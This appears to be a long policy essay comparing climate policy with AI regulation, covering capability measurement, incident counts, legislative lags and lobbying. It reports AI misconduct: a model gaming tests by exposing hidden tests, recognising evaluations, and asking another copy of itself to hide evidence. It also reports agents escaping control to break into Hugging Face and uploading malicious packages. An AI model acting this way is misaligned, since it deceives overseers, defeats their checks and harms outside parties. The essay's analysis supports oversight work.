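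A composite index combines many benchmarks into one score, so the quirks of any single benchmark matter less. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes unreleased models. METR, a small nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, used Anthropic's version in a November 2026 study of the company. It found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI's help with research, though with great uncertainty, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending and other inputs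 explain much of it, the writer Ramez Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

METR's own time horizon is easier to understand because its unit is hours of human work. It is the length of the tasks that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR estimates how long skilled people take on each of a set of software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success against human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses the stated rate. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying the resulting chart for signs that the boom is slowing or speeding up.

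METR's task lengths are less reliable than they look. Of the 228 tasks in the suite METR (2026) released in January, 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR did time were a very small and biased sample, and that the tasks are unlike real work, since a computer can score all of them and few penalise mistakes. METR acknowledges the second point. Equal steps on the chart also aren't equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

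In June 2026 the method gave three very different results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR (2026) scored the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same standard software. In one task the model hid code in its trial submissions that exposed the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

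| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. The largest is at least 24 times the smallest, a gap of between four and five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. The top of the Charney panel's range for warming was only three times the bottom, even though the panel was predicting the future and METR was testing an existing model. METR still judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, but it based that judgment on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

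The newest measurement is METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on some of the work that a computer can check. But when METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

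Records of real work give much shorter times than the benchmarks. In the same month OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, finished the company's research tasks. On tasks of two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. By type of work, it ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of that gap arises because METR measures a task by how long it takes a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. The rest is probably because real work is messier than benchmark tasks.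 A legislator who wanted to write a time horizon into law would have to choose between measures that differ more than thirtyfold.

Incident counts measure something closer to harm, but they depend on who looks for incidents and who admits to them. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026 Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its agents hacking other companies and Meta had disclosed one. Security researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had hit more than two dozen further sites, which the company had not confirmed. They also said that the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a store of shared software, and tried to steal passwords and keys. OpenAI agreed that its agents had been on RubyGems but called their actions "benign". Someone counting incidents could record the RubyGems case as 2,000, one or none. Nobody outside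 the companies knows how many agents ran without trouble, so the count can't be converted into a rate.

A fall in the count would not be reassuring either. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating as a good sign in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

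Developers also set their own danger thresholds. Anthropic will reach one of its thresholds when AI help lets it make two years of research progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal development, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors). In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had not reached the threshold, and it let METR spend 11 weeks inside the company checking. METR's best estimate was that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic could be on either side of the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed it, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

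Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic chose the threshold, holds the data and decides who sees them. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, which may well be true, was that the material could help competitors.

### Why better tests would not be enough

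Longer tasks and stricter rules against cheating would improve these measures but, for several reasons, would not make any of them a measurement like temperature.

Warmer air does damage directly, by drying out fields and melting ice, but a capable AI system does damage only if somebody directs it to, or if it pursues goals its makers didn't intend and the safeguards fail. Futrelle notes that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in showed no superhuman intelligence. They were well coordinated and very persistent, and a capability index hardly measures those traits. METR thinks current models' limited capability still constrains the risk of losing control of them, but it expects models' goals and conduct to matter more as the models improve.

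Benchmarks also stop being useful once models learn to pass them. Somebody then writes a harder one, but its scores can't be combined with the old ones in a single series. METR designed the time horizon to solve this by putting many tests on one scale, but by early 2026 it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could only place its horizon between 5 and 66 hours. Adding new tasks changes earlier estimates. In its January revision, METR cut its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. In March, METR (2026) described fixing a statistical mistake, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent.

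Climate scientists have also had to combine temperature records made with different methods. Sailors once measured sea temperature by hauling up a bucket of water and later read it at the engine's water intake, which gives a warmer result. Scientists compared the two methods and corrected for the difference. METR, however, could re-test only some of the older models, partly because companies had withdrawn others from public use. METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, says that METR may skip some new releases.

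A thermometer doesn't affect the weather, but some AI systems can tell when someone is testing them. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR of cases in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misconduct. A system that behaves well because it recognises a test will get a reassuring score, and a better test of the same kind may not expose it. METR thinks checking for this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which tests before release don't provide.

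The hardest problem to fix is the lack of a theory that converts capability into a probability of disaster. AI does have one regularity that resembles a physical law, which researchers call a scaling law. As developers add computing power, data and model size, a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve. But the curve describes only prediction error, and Kolt and colleagues explain that the particular abilities a model gains along the way remain highly unpredictable. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Operations are as easy to count as tonnes of coal, but nobody can calculate from the count how much danger a model adds. Even if every test score is exact, the p in the earlier calculation on waiting has to come from judgement.

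### Whether a signal would have helped

Governments had the temperature record throughout the delay in climate policy, and Hansen cited it to the Senate 34 years before Congress passed a large climate law. Good measurements did not prevent disputes, either. In the 1990s, satellite data seemed to show little warming in the lower atmosphere, and opponents of the Kyoto Protocol emphasized this. Other scientists later found errors in the corrections for the satellites' drifting orbits, and the discrepancy with surface records mostly disappeared.

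Few people read temperature series, and researchers have mostly found that experiencing heat and storms has only small effects on climate opinion. Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin (2012) matched American survey answers to local weather. For every three degrees Fahrenheit that the past week had been warmer than normal, people were about one percentage point more likely to agree that there was solid evidence of global warming, and the effect soon faded. Peter Howe and colleagues (2019) reviewed 73 papers on weather and climate opinion and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect.

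People also get used to change. Frances Moore and colleagues (2019) studied how often Americans tweeted about unusual temperatures and estimated that people base their idea of normal weather on the previous two to eight years. Slow warming is hardly noticeable over so short a period.

Wildfires have a stronger effect, but almost only on people who already lean towards climate policy. In a 2020 paper, Chad Hazlett and Matto Mildenberger compared how California neighbourhoods at different distances from recent wildfires voted on costly climate-related ballot measures. Living within 5 kilometres of a fire raised support by 5 to 6 percentage points, and the effect shrank with distance. Nearly all of the increase came from Democratic areas, and the effect was close to zero in strongly Republican ones.

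Judges and officials still used temperature measurements when voters ignored them. The EPA needed them for the endangerment finding, and negotiators could not have written the Paris temperature goals without an agreed way to measure temperature. The lack of a similar measure for AI is therefore a bigger problem for writing triggers into law than for winning over the public.

A number can mislead as well. The 1.5°C goal that campaigners took for a cliff edge did focus attention and make it possible to hold governments to account, as *Notes from the other existential risk* grants. But the science points to many separate thresholds at different temperatures, some playing out over a decade and others over thousands of years. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. (The goal refers to an average over about two decades, so one hot year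 didn't formally breach it, but this was a hard message to give after years of talk about a cliff.)

The essay describes the same habit in arguments about when AI will reach human level. Anthropic's threshold has a similar weakness, since a company that has sped up 1.9 times differs very little from one that has sped up 2.1 times. A fixed line is still useful because people know in advance when they must act, but it is a mistake to believe that everything is safe until the line is crossed and lost afterward.

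### Incidents in place of a signal

Without an agreed measurement like temperature, a shocking event might serve instead. The obvious candidate is the break-in at Hugging Face, which a large group of OpenAI's agents carried out in July 2026 after escaping the company's control.

The companies reacted most visibly. Documented work on safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77 percent between January and September, and OpenAI reports that the growth sped up after its response to the break-in. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

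Legislators were slower. Futrelle describes new demands for regulation in Washington in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. By November, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), requirements for outside audits were gradually taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and arguments in Congress. Auditors such as METR still had access only when company policy allowed it.

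There is little evidence that the public shares the experts' priorities. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of people were concerned about job losses and 27 percent about AI systems going rogue, the lowest-ranked concern.

Some people discounted the break-in because it happened in a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off. Ordinary users don't get models in that state, so the point is relevant, but it doesn't explain how agents in a test reached another company's computers. Other sceptics, many of them on the left, dismissed the summer's alarms as marketing. Futrelle, himself a critic of the industry, replies that Coxon was not advertising the company, since he publicly denounced it as he left. The marketing theory fits some statements by chief executives better than it fits a break-in that considerably embarrassed OpenAI.

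People have explained away extreme weather in much the same way, by calling each storm or heatwave bad luck. *Notes from the other existential risk* lists Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Pakistan's floods in 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026 as disasters that led, or look likely to lead, to no change in proportion to the problem. Climate scientists can now partly answer the bad-luck argument. In 2004 Peter Stott, Dáithí Stone and Myles Allen used climate models to estimate that human influence had very probably at least doubled the risk of a heatwave like the one that struck Europe in 2003. Nobody can do this calculation for the Hugging Face break-in. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated it, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", but this is her judgement, and there is no model to test it against a sceptic's estimate of 1 percent.

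Some disasters have produced laws quickly. In the autumn of 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 Americans. The following June, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. A version of the bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933, and women's organisations had campaigned for it. Everybody could see who had died and what had killed them. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, and most voters had probably never heard of the company.

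## Faster change and shorter time to respond

After the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, Congress took about eight months to pass a drug law. Binding climate rules took between two and 33 years, depending on where one starts and stops counting. For AI, the wait so far ranges from about two years to more than eleven. AI systems also change far more than the climate does over the same period.

### Counting the lags

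For climate, the two usual starting points are the Charney report of 1979 and James Hansen's testimony of 1988.

| Binding climate rule | Years since Charney | Years since Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Finland's carbon tax, 1990 | 11 | 2 |
| Kyoto Protocol takes force, 2005 | 26 | 17 |
| Britain's climate act, 2008 | 29 | 20 |
| First US greenhouse gas standards for cars, model year 2012 | 33 | 24 |

Finland's tax began at only about one euro per tonne of carbon dioxide. Kyoto was the first agreement to bind many countries to emissions limits, so 17 years from Hansen's testimony is probably the fairest single figure.

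For AI, the count below starts on 30 May 2023, when the heads of the leading companies signed the statement on extinction.

| AI law | Became law | Main duties begin | Time since the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2025 | 2 years 2 months |
| EU AI Act, power to enforce those duties | August 2024 | August 2026 | 3 years 2 months |
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 2 years 7 months |
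| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | 3 years 7 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2028 | 4 years 7 months |

Counted from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, the first European duties took eleven years, as long as Finland's tax took after Charney.

The choice of law matters just as much. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than three months after the 2023 statement, but officials had published a draft that April and were mostly concerned with what chatbots may tell people. Colorado enacted the first broad American AI law in May 2024. It covers automated decisions in areas such as jobs, housing and credit, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Neither law addresses the hazard in the statement.

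The European law partly addresses it, but some of the law's speed was luck. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them while they were already considering the bill. A government that started from nothing in 2023 would probably have taken longer.

### What the laws require

All three American laws apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents. California allows 15 days for a report and New York 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois also allows 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger. Hunton's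 *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* describes Illinois as the first state to require yearly outside audits. Most of the Illinois law's duties, including the audits, don't begin until 2028. In New York and Illinois, a company can pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

The definitions in these laws do cover the hazard the experts warned about. New York treats a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* lists the routes to such an incident, including expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack without human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. Illinois requires a report if, outside a controlled test, a model deceives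 its developer to escape oversight in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The agents that broke into Hugging Face started inside a test but ended up on another company's computers, so lawyers could argue either way about whether a case like that must be reported.

SB 53's duties are much weaker than its definitions. A company may release a model that it considers dangerous if its own framework allows this and it tells the truth about it. The right climate comparison is therefore a rule about reporting emissions, which the United States adopted early. In November 1990, two years and five months after Hansen's testimony, President George H. W. Bush signed amendments to the Clean Air Act that required power stations in a new acid rain programme to measure and report their carbon dioxide emissions. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 two years and four months after the extinction statement. By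 this measure, American legislators have acted about as quickly on AI as they did on climate. The first federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars came about two decades after the reporting rule.

The European Union has gone further by requiring developers of models that pose a systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, as well as describe it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, and it can require a company to withdraw a model from the European market. If the policy lag ends only when a government can stop something, it lasted three years and two months in Europe, compared with 17 years for Kyoto, and it hasn't ended in the United States.

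Congress has moved slowly even though members of both parties have written bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft in June 2026, then split it into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. Several passed the House Science Committee in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by mid-September and that Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". His and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which contains the safety rules for the most powerful systems, had not yet had a hearing.

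### How far AI moves during one bill

California took 23 months to get from the introduction of SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, to the day SB 53 took effect. Two years is therefore a fair guess for a legislature that is trying. A quantity that doubles every d months grows over T months by a factor of

2^(T/d).

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, has doubled at different speeds depending on the period and the set of tasks.

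| Doubling time | Rise in two years | Rise in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (METR's first estimate, 2025) | 11-fold | 35-fold |
| 4 months (a common recent estimate) | 64-fold | 512-fold |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | about 100-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| 89 days (METR in January 2026, for the trend since 2024) | about 300-fold | about 5,000-fold |

With a doubling time of four months, two years contain six doublings, a 64-fold increase. With a doubling time of 89 days, they contain about 8.2 doublings. The 3.6-month figure comes from the update by Kinniment and colleagues, which *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information. Over two years, carbon dioxide in the air rises by about 5 parts per million, or slightly more than 1 percent.

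A task 64 times as long is not 64 times as difficult, and nobody knows how much more dangerous a model becomes when its horizon doubles. The starting horizon is also uncertain. METR's (2026) estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol span more than four doublings, compared with only six doublings over the course of a two-year bill.

The trend may also not apply outside the tests. Naam points out that the length of real research task that OpenAI's agents finish 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence, but it comes from real work. However, companies keep their most capable models private for a time, so a chart of public models lags behind them. The table shows what a legislature would face if the test trend held and carried over to real work, and even its slowest row would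 be a large change for a law to accommodate.

Fixed thresholds in the law also become outdated. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors estimated that training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train when Newsom signed SB 53 would take about 1.6 × 10^25 two years later, so a developer could build an equally capable model without being covered by the law. Developers at the frontier will still be covered, because they keep using more computing power. If a system's time horizon doubles every four months, it would also grow eightfold between yearly audits.

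Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI, though not how people use it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The main objection to this freeze is that AI changes too quickly. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, said on a Washington panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He fears that states could not respond to new risks during the freeze. This is a strong objection to a freeze with nothing in its place, but the draft also included federal duties, such as an audit every six months. The freeze and the duties would both lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. States can be slow too; Fiefia withdrew his own AI bill earlier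 in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, which would mostly meet Fiefia's objection.

### Less time to correct mistakes

Climate policy has depended heavily on second attempts. The European Union opened its carbon market in 2005 and gave companies too many permits, so the price fell almost to zero in 2007. Another glut followed the financial crisis, and the Union did not start withdrawing surplus permits automatically until 2019. The market now works reasonably well. The 14 years of repair did harm, but they did not ruin the policy, because emissions in any one year add only a little to the cumulative total.

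Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024, note that governments took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that "for AI, decades could be too long". They want institutions with technical staff and the authority to act quickly. New York shows how new such institutions are. Its new oversight office will enforce the RAISE Act from January 2027, and the state's attorney general announced a unit for AI enforcement only on 17 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The office can make rules itself, so it can fix some mistakes without returning to the legislature. On the Washington panel, an industry representative pointed out that nobody has yet defined what an AI audit should measure. People usually work out such definitions through experience, including some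 flawed early audits.

### A stock that builds and a capability that spreads

Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, and at the IPCC's rate of warming per tonne, a year of emissions at about 40 billion tonnes adds a little under 0.02°C. The warming from a year's delay can therefore be calculated. Late action still prevents warming that has not yet happened, which is why even the weak climate policy of the past 30 years was worth having.

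AI is different once a capability leaves its developer's control. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, and the Commission's new power depends on this. But if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), or a thief copies them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model, and no regulator can recall the copies. A safeguard that might work completely if imposed the day before release may do nothing a day later. For this reason, it makes sense that the Illinois law requires large developers to protect the weights of unreleased models.

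Roman Yampolskiy, one of the most pessimistic forecasters, drew a related contrast in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He compared climate change to a "soft takeoff", in which AI passes human ability gradually, and thought advanced AI might be less forgiving. He may be right, but much of the harm from AI so far has been gradual. AI fraud, for example, grows as more people use the tools, and a late law against it still helps. The contrast with carbon dioxide applies to harms that follow from a single release or escape.

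### Who would be harmed, and when

Speed also removes two obstacles that slowed climate policy. The first is that the people who pay for climate rules are often not the people the rules protect. A 60-year-old senator who heard Hansen in 1988 could expect to die before the worst warming arrived, and many of its victims would live in other countries. If an AI catastrophe comes within several years, as some experts mentioned in Resources expect, the victims would include today's voters, legislators and chief executives.

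The second is discounting, which means counting a future loss as smaller than the same loss today. Economists do this partly because money invested now grows. A loss L that arrives in t years is worth L / (1 + r)^t today, where r is the discount rate. The climate economists Nicholas Stern and William Nordhaus disagreed sharply about r. Stern's 2006 review for the British government used about 1.4 percent, while Nordhaus preferred a rate closer to market returns, about 4 percent or more. The choice of rate affects the present value of a $1 trillion loss as follows.

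| Years until the loss | Value today at 1.4% | Value today at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $933 billion | $822 billion |
| 24 | $716 billion | $390 billion |
| 100 | $249 billion | $20 billion |

Stern would spend more than twelve times as much as Nordhaus to prevent a loss a century away, but only about 13 percent more to prevent one five years away. Their dispute over how much to discount future losses would hardly matter if the faster AI forecasts are right.

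This advantage only matters with people who believe the forecasts. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in September that the industry's warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Voters do seem to care about AI. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), more than half of those in an NBC exit poll that month said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But the question put AI together with data centres, which people can see and which may raise their electricity bills, so the result is weak evidence that voters fear a catastrophe. The benefits of AI are also expected soon, so a politician who restrains it may be blamed within the same term for a medicine or a job that didn't appear.

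### Early and late forecasts

How much speed matters depends on when much more capable systems arrive, and informed people disagree about that by decades. The blogger thezvi is near the early end, and reads METR's study of Anthropic as evidence that AI could soon take over its own development. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors, less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or a bottleneck could slow progress.

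The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, is near the other end. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. The panel used a demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Those who expect automated research soon are predicting something narrower, which explains part of the disagreement. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

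If the early forecasts are right, a comparison with climate is almost useless as a guide to timing. Illinois would begin its audits in 2028, at about the time the systems it wants to audit were designing their successors, and a federal bill would come later still. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, who said in September that passing an AI bill "would be impossible" before the elections and probably also in the session after them. On the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year, and a privacy advocate did not expect one. If the early forecasts are right and Congress does not act in time, most of the rules that apply will be those already in force, above all Europe's.

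The late forecasts give governments much more time, but rules could still arrive only a few years before general AI. Suppose AI policy moved at the speed of climate policy, starting from the 2023 statement. An equivalent of Kyoto, which took 17 years, would arrive in 2040, and an equivalent of the first American car standards, which came 24 years after Hansen's warning, would arrive in 2047. If general AI comes in 2050, legislators would have ten years to repair the 2040 rules but only three to repair the 2047 rules. In the earlier calculation about waiting, a late date raises q, the chance of learning the truth in time, which makes it more reasonable to wait before imposing expensive rules. It also brings back some of the disagreement over discounting, since a loss 24 years away is worth nearly twice as much at Stern's discount rate as at Nordhaus's.

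Bengio and colleagues propose a way for the two camps to agree on a law without agreeing on when general AI will arrive. As with if-then commitments, their requirements would take effect only when AI reaches set milestones and would relax if progress slowed, so someone who expects general AI in 2050 would give up little. They also want developers to make a safety case, a structured argument that a system keeps risks within acceptable limits, which is easier to write for a weak system than a strong one. Someone would still have to choose the milestones. The version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan is rewriting would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, which Lau and colleagues say is the milestone that worries the early forecasters most. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December.

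## Concentrated industry interests

Congress never voted on most of the climate bills its members wrote, and it may never vote on the FRONTIER Act either. Political scientists often explain the climate failures by pointing out that a few industries would have paid most of the cost of a benefit everyone would have shared. Strict AI rules would divide costs and benefits in much the same way, but the AI companies have behaved quite differently from the oil companies.

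### Why small groups often win

The economist Mancur Olson gave the standard explanation in a 1965 book and later summarised it in a dictionary entry, *collective action* (Olson, 2008). Suppose all the farmers who grow a crop would gain from a tariff on imports. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the group lobbying for it, and his own dues will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes. A farmer who thinks only of his income therefore keeps the money. The problem is worse in larger groups, because each of ten identical members gets a tenth of whatever his own effort wins, while each of a million gets a millionth.

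Some groups escape the problem because they are small enough for members to bargain with each other. Others offer selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. For example, a doctors' association may give its members journals and insurance. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed usually have neither advantage.

Companies can have far more reason to fight a rule than citizens have to support it. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $2 billion each and be worth $100 to each of 300 million people, so that the public would gain three times what the companies would lose. A company that spends $10 million fighting the rule comes out ahead if this cuts the rule's chances by more than half a percentage point (0.005 × $2 billion = $10 million). A citizen who gives $10 to support the rule comes out ahead only if the gift raises its chances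 by more than 10 percentage points (0.1 × $100 = $10), which no $10 gift does.

Olson's theory is incomplete, since environmental groups have millions of members who get little for their dues beyond the satisfaction of helping. But it predicts fairly well which side will have more money.

### Lobbying on climate

Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, searched nearly two million federal lobbying records for terms such as "global warming" and "cap and trade". He estimated that organisations of all kinds spent more than $2 billion lobbying on climate between 2000 and 2016, or 3.9 percent of all federal lobbying spending. Electric utilities spent the most, $554 million, followed by fossil fuel companies with $370 million and transport companies with $252 million. Industries that produced or used fossil fuels outspent environmental groups and renewable energy firms by about ten to one.

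Spending rose and fell with the chance that a climate law would pass. It was $58 million in the Congress of 2001–2002, when that chance was small, and $716 million in 2009–2010, when Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency. Annual spending peaked at $362 million in 2009, and by 2015–2016 the two-year total had fallen to $154 million.

These figures don't show that the money stopped the 2009 bill to cap emissions. Brulle counted lobbying on both sides, and the House passed the bill in the year lobbying spending peaked, though the Senate never voted on it. He also cites a study of 98 policy disputes in which each side's resources had few consistent effects on who won. The study did find a strong bias towards leaving the law as it was, which helps whoever wants to block a change.

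The House vote provides better evidence. *Who Governs Climate Change* matched the vote to local business records and found that representatives were less likely to support the bill if their districts had more carbon-intensive firms, and more likely if they had more clean-technology firms. Conservative members responded most strongly to local firms, but organised public opinion could weaken the effect. *Supply chain linkages and the extended carbon coalition* (Cory, Lerner and Osgood, 2021) found that most corporate opposition to climate action came from outside the highest-emitting industries, apparently because it spread to the emitters' suppliers and customers. The coalition against a rule can therefore include many more companies than the rule regulates. For AI, it could include businesses that depend on the models.

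### What the AI companies could lose

The political scientists Jeff Colgan, Jessica Green and Thomas Hale have refined Olson's theory by looking at what each side owns. Some people own assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields and coal plants, and climate policy makes these worth less. Others own assets that climate change damages, such as beach houses and fisheries. Each side fights for policies that protect its property, and it fights hardest when it could lose everything and cannot sell or convert its assets. The balance of power shifts as asset values change, because richer owners have more influence. A car maker that invests heavily in electric vehicles may come to support rules it used to oppose.

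The AI industry's assets are growing very fast. After the first-quarter results of 2026, the technology site Tom's Hardware put the year's planned capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, 77 percent more than in 2025. Much of this pays for data centres and chips. At about $2 billion a day, the four companies invest as much in less than two days as all organisations in America together spent on climate lobbying in 17 years, so they could easily afford to lobby far more than they do.

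A duty to publish a safety framework would barely affect the value of this investment, but a ban on training more capable models would reduce it sharply, although the companies could still sell the models they already have. AI hardware wears out or goes out of date quickly. Cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, whereas a coal plant can run for forty, so a limit announced six years ahead would strand few of today's chips. That should make an AI limit easier to negotiate than a coal phase-out, but people who expect dangerous systems soon don't think they can wait six years.

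Anthropic has been the AI industry's most active supporter of regulation, even though firms that own little besides AI should resist rules most if their assets determine their position. OpenAI and Anthropic fit that description far better than Google, which also has a huge advertising business. Drahos's theory of climate politics in *Breaking ranks* fits this case better. He argues that a business coalition is most likely to split when some members could adapt at low cost and also face intense pressure from people who want regulation. Anthropic meets both conditions, since it wrote safety frameworks before any law required them and many of its staff joined because they worry about AI. A chipmaker such as Nvidia, whose sales depend on the whole industry expanding, meets neither.

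Some groups have a financial stake in limiting harm from AI, as beach-house owners do with climate change. AI companies have used writers' copyrighted work without permission, AI agents can attack the computer systems of hospitals and banks, and insurers have to pay for some of the damage. In 2025 several large American insurers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. These insurers have not yet begun lobbying to reduce the risks, but they would be powerful allies for anyone who wants stricter rules.

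### AI lobbying in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all set company records for federal lobbying between July and September 2026. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a total of $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at about $7.5 million. The companies report under different accounting rules, so their figures are not exactly comparable. By the watchdog's count, the three had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, half of it in 2026.

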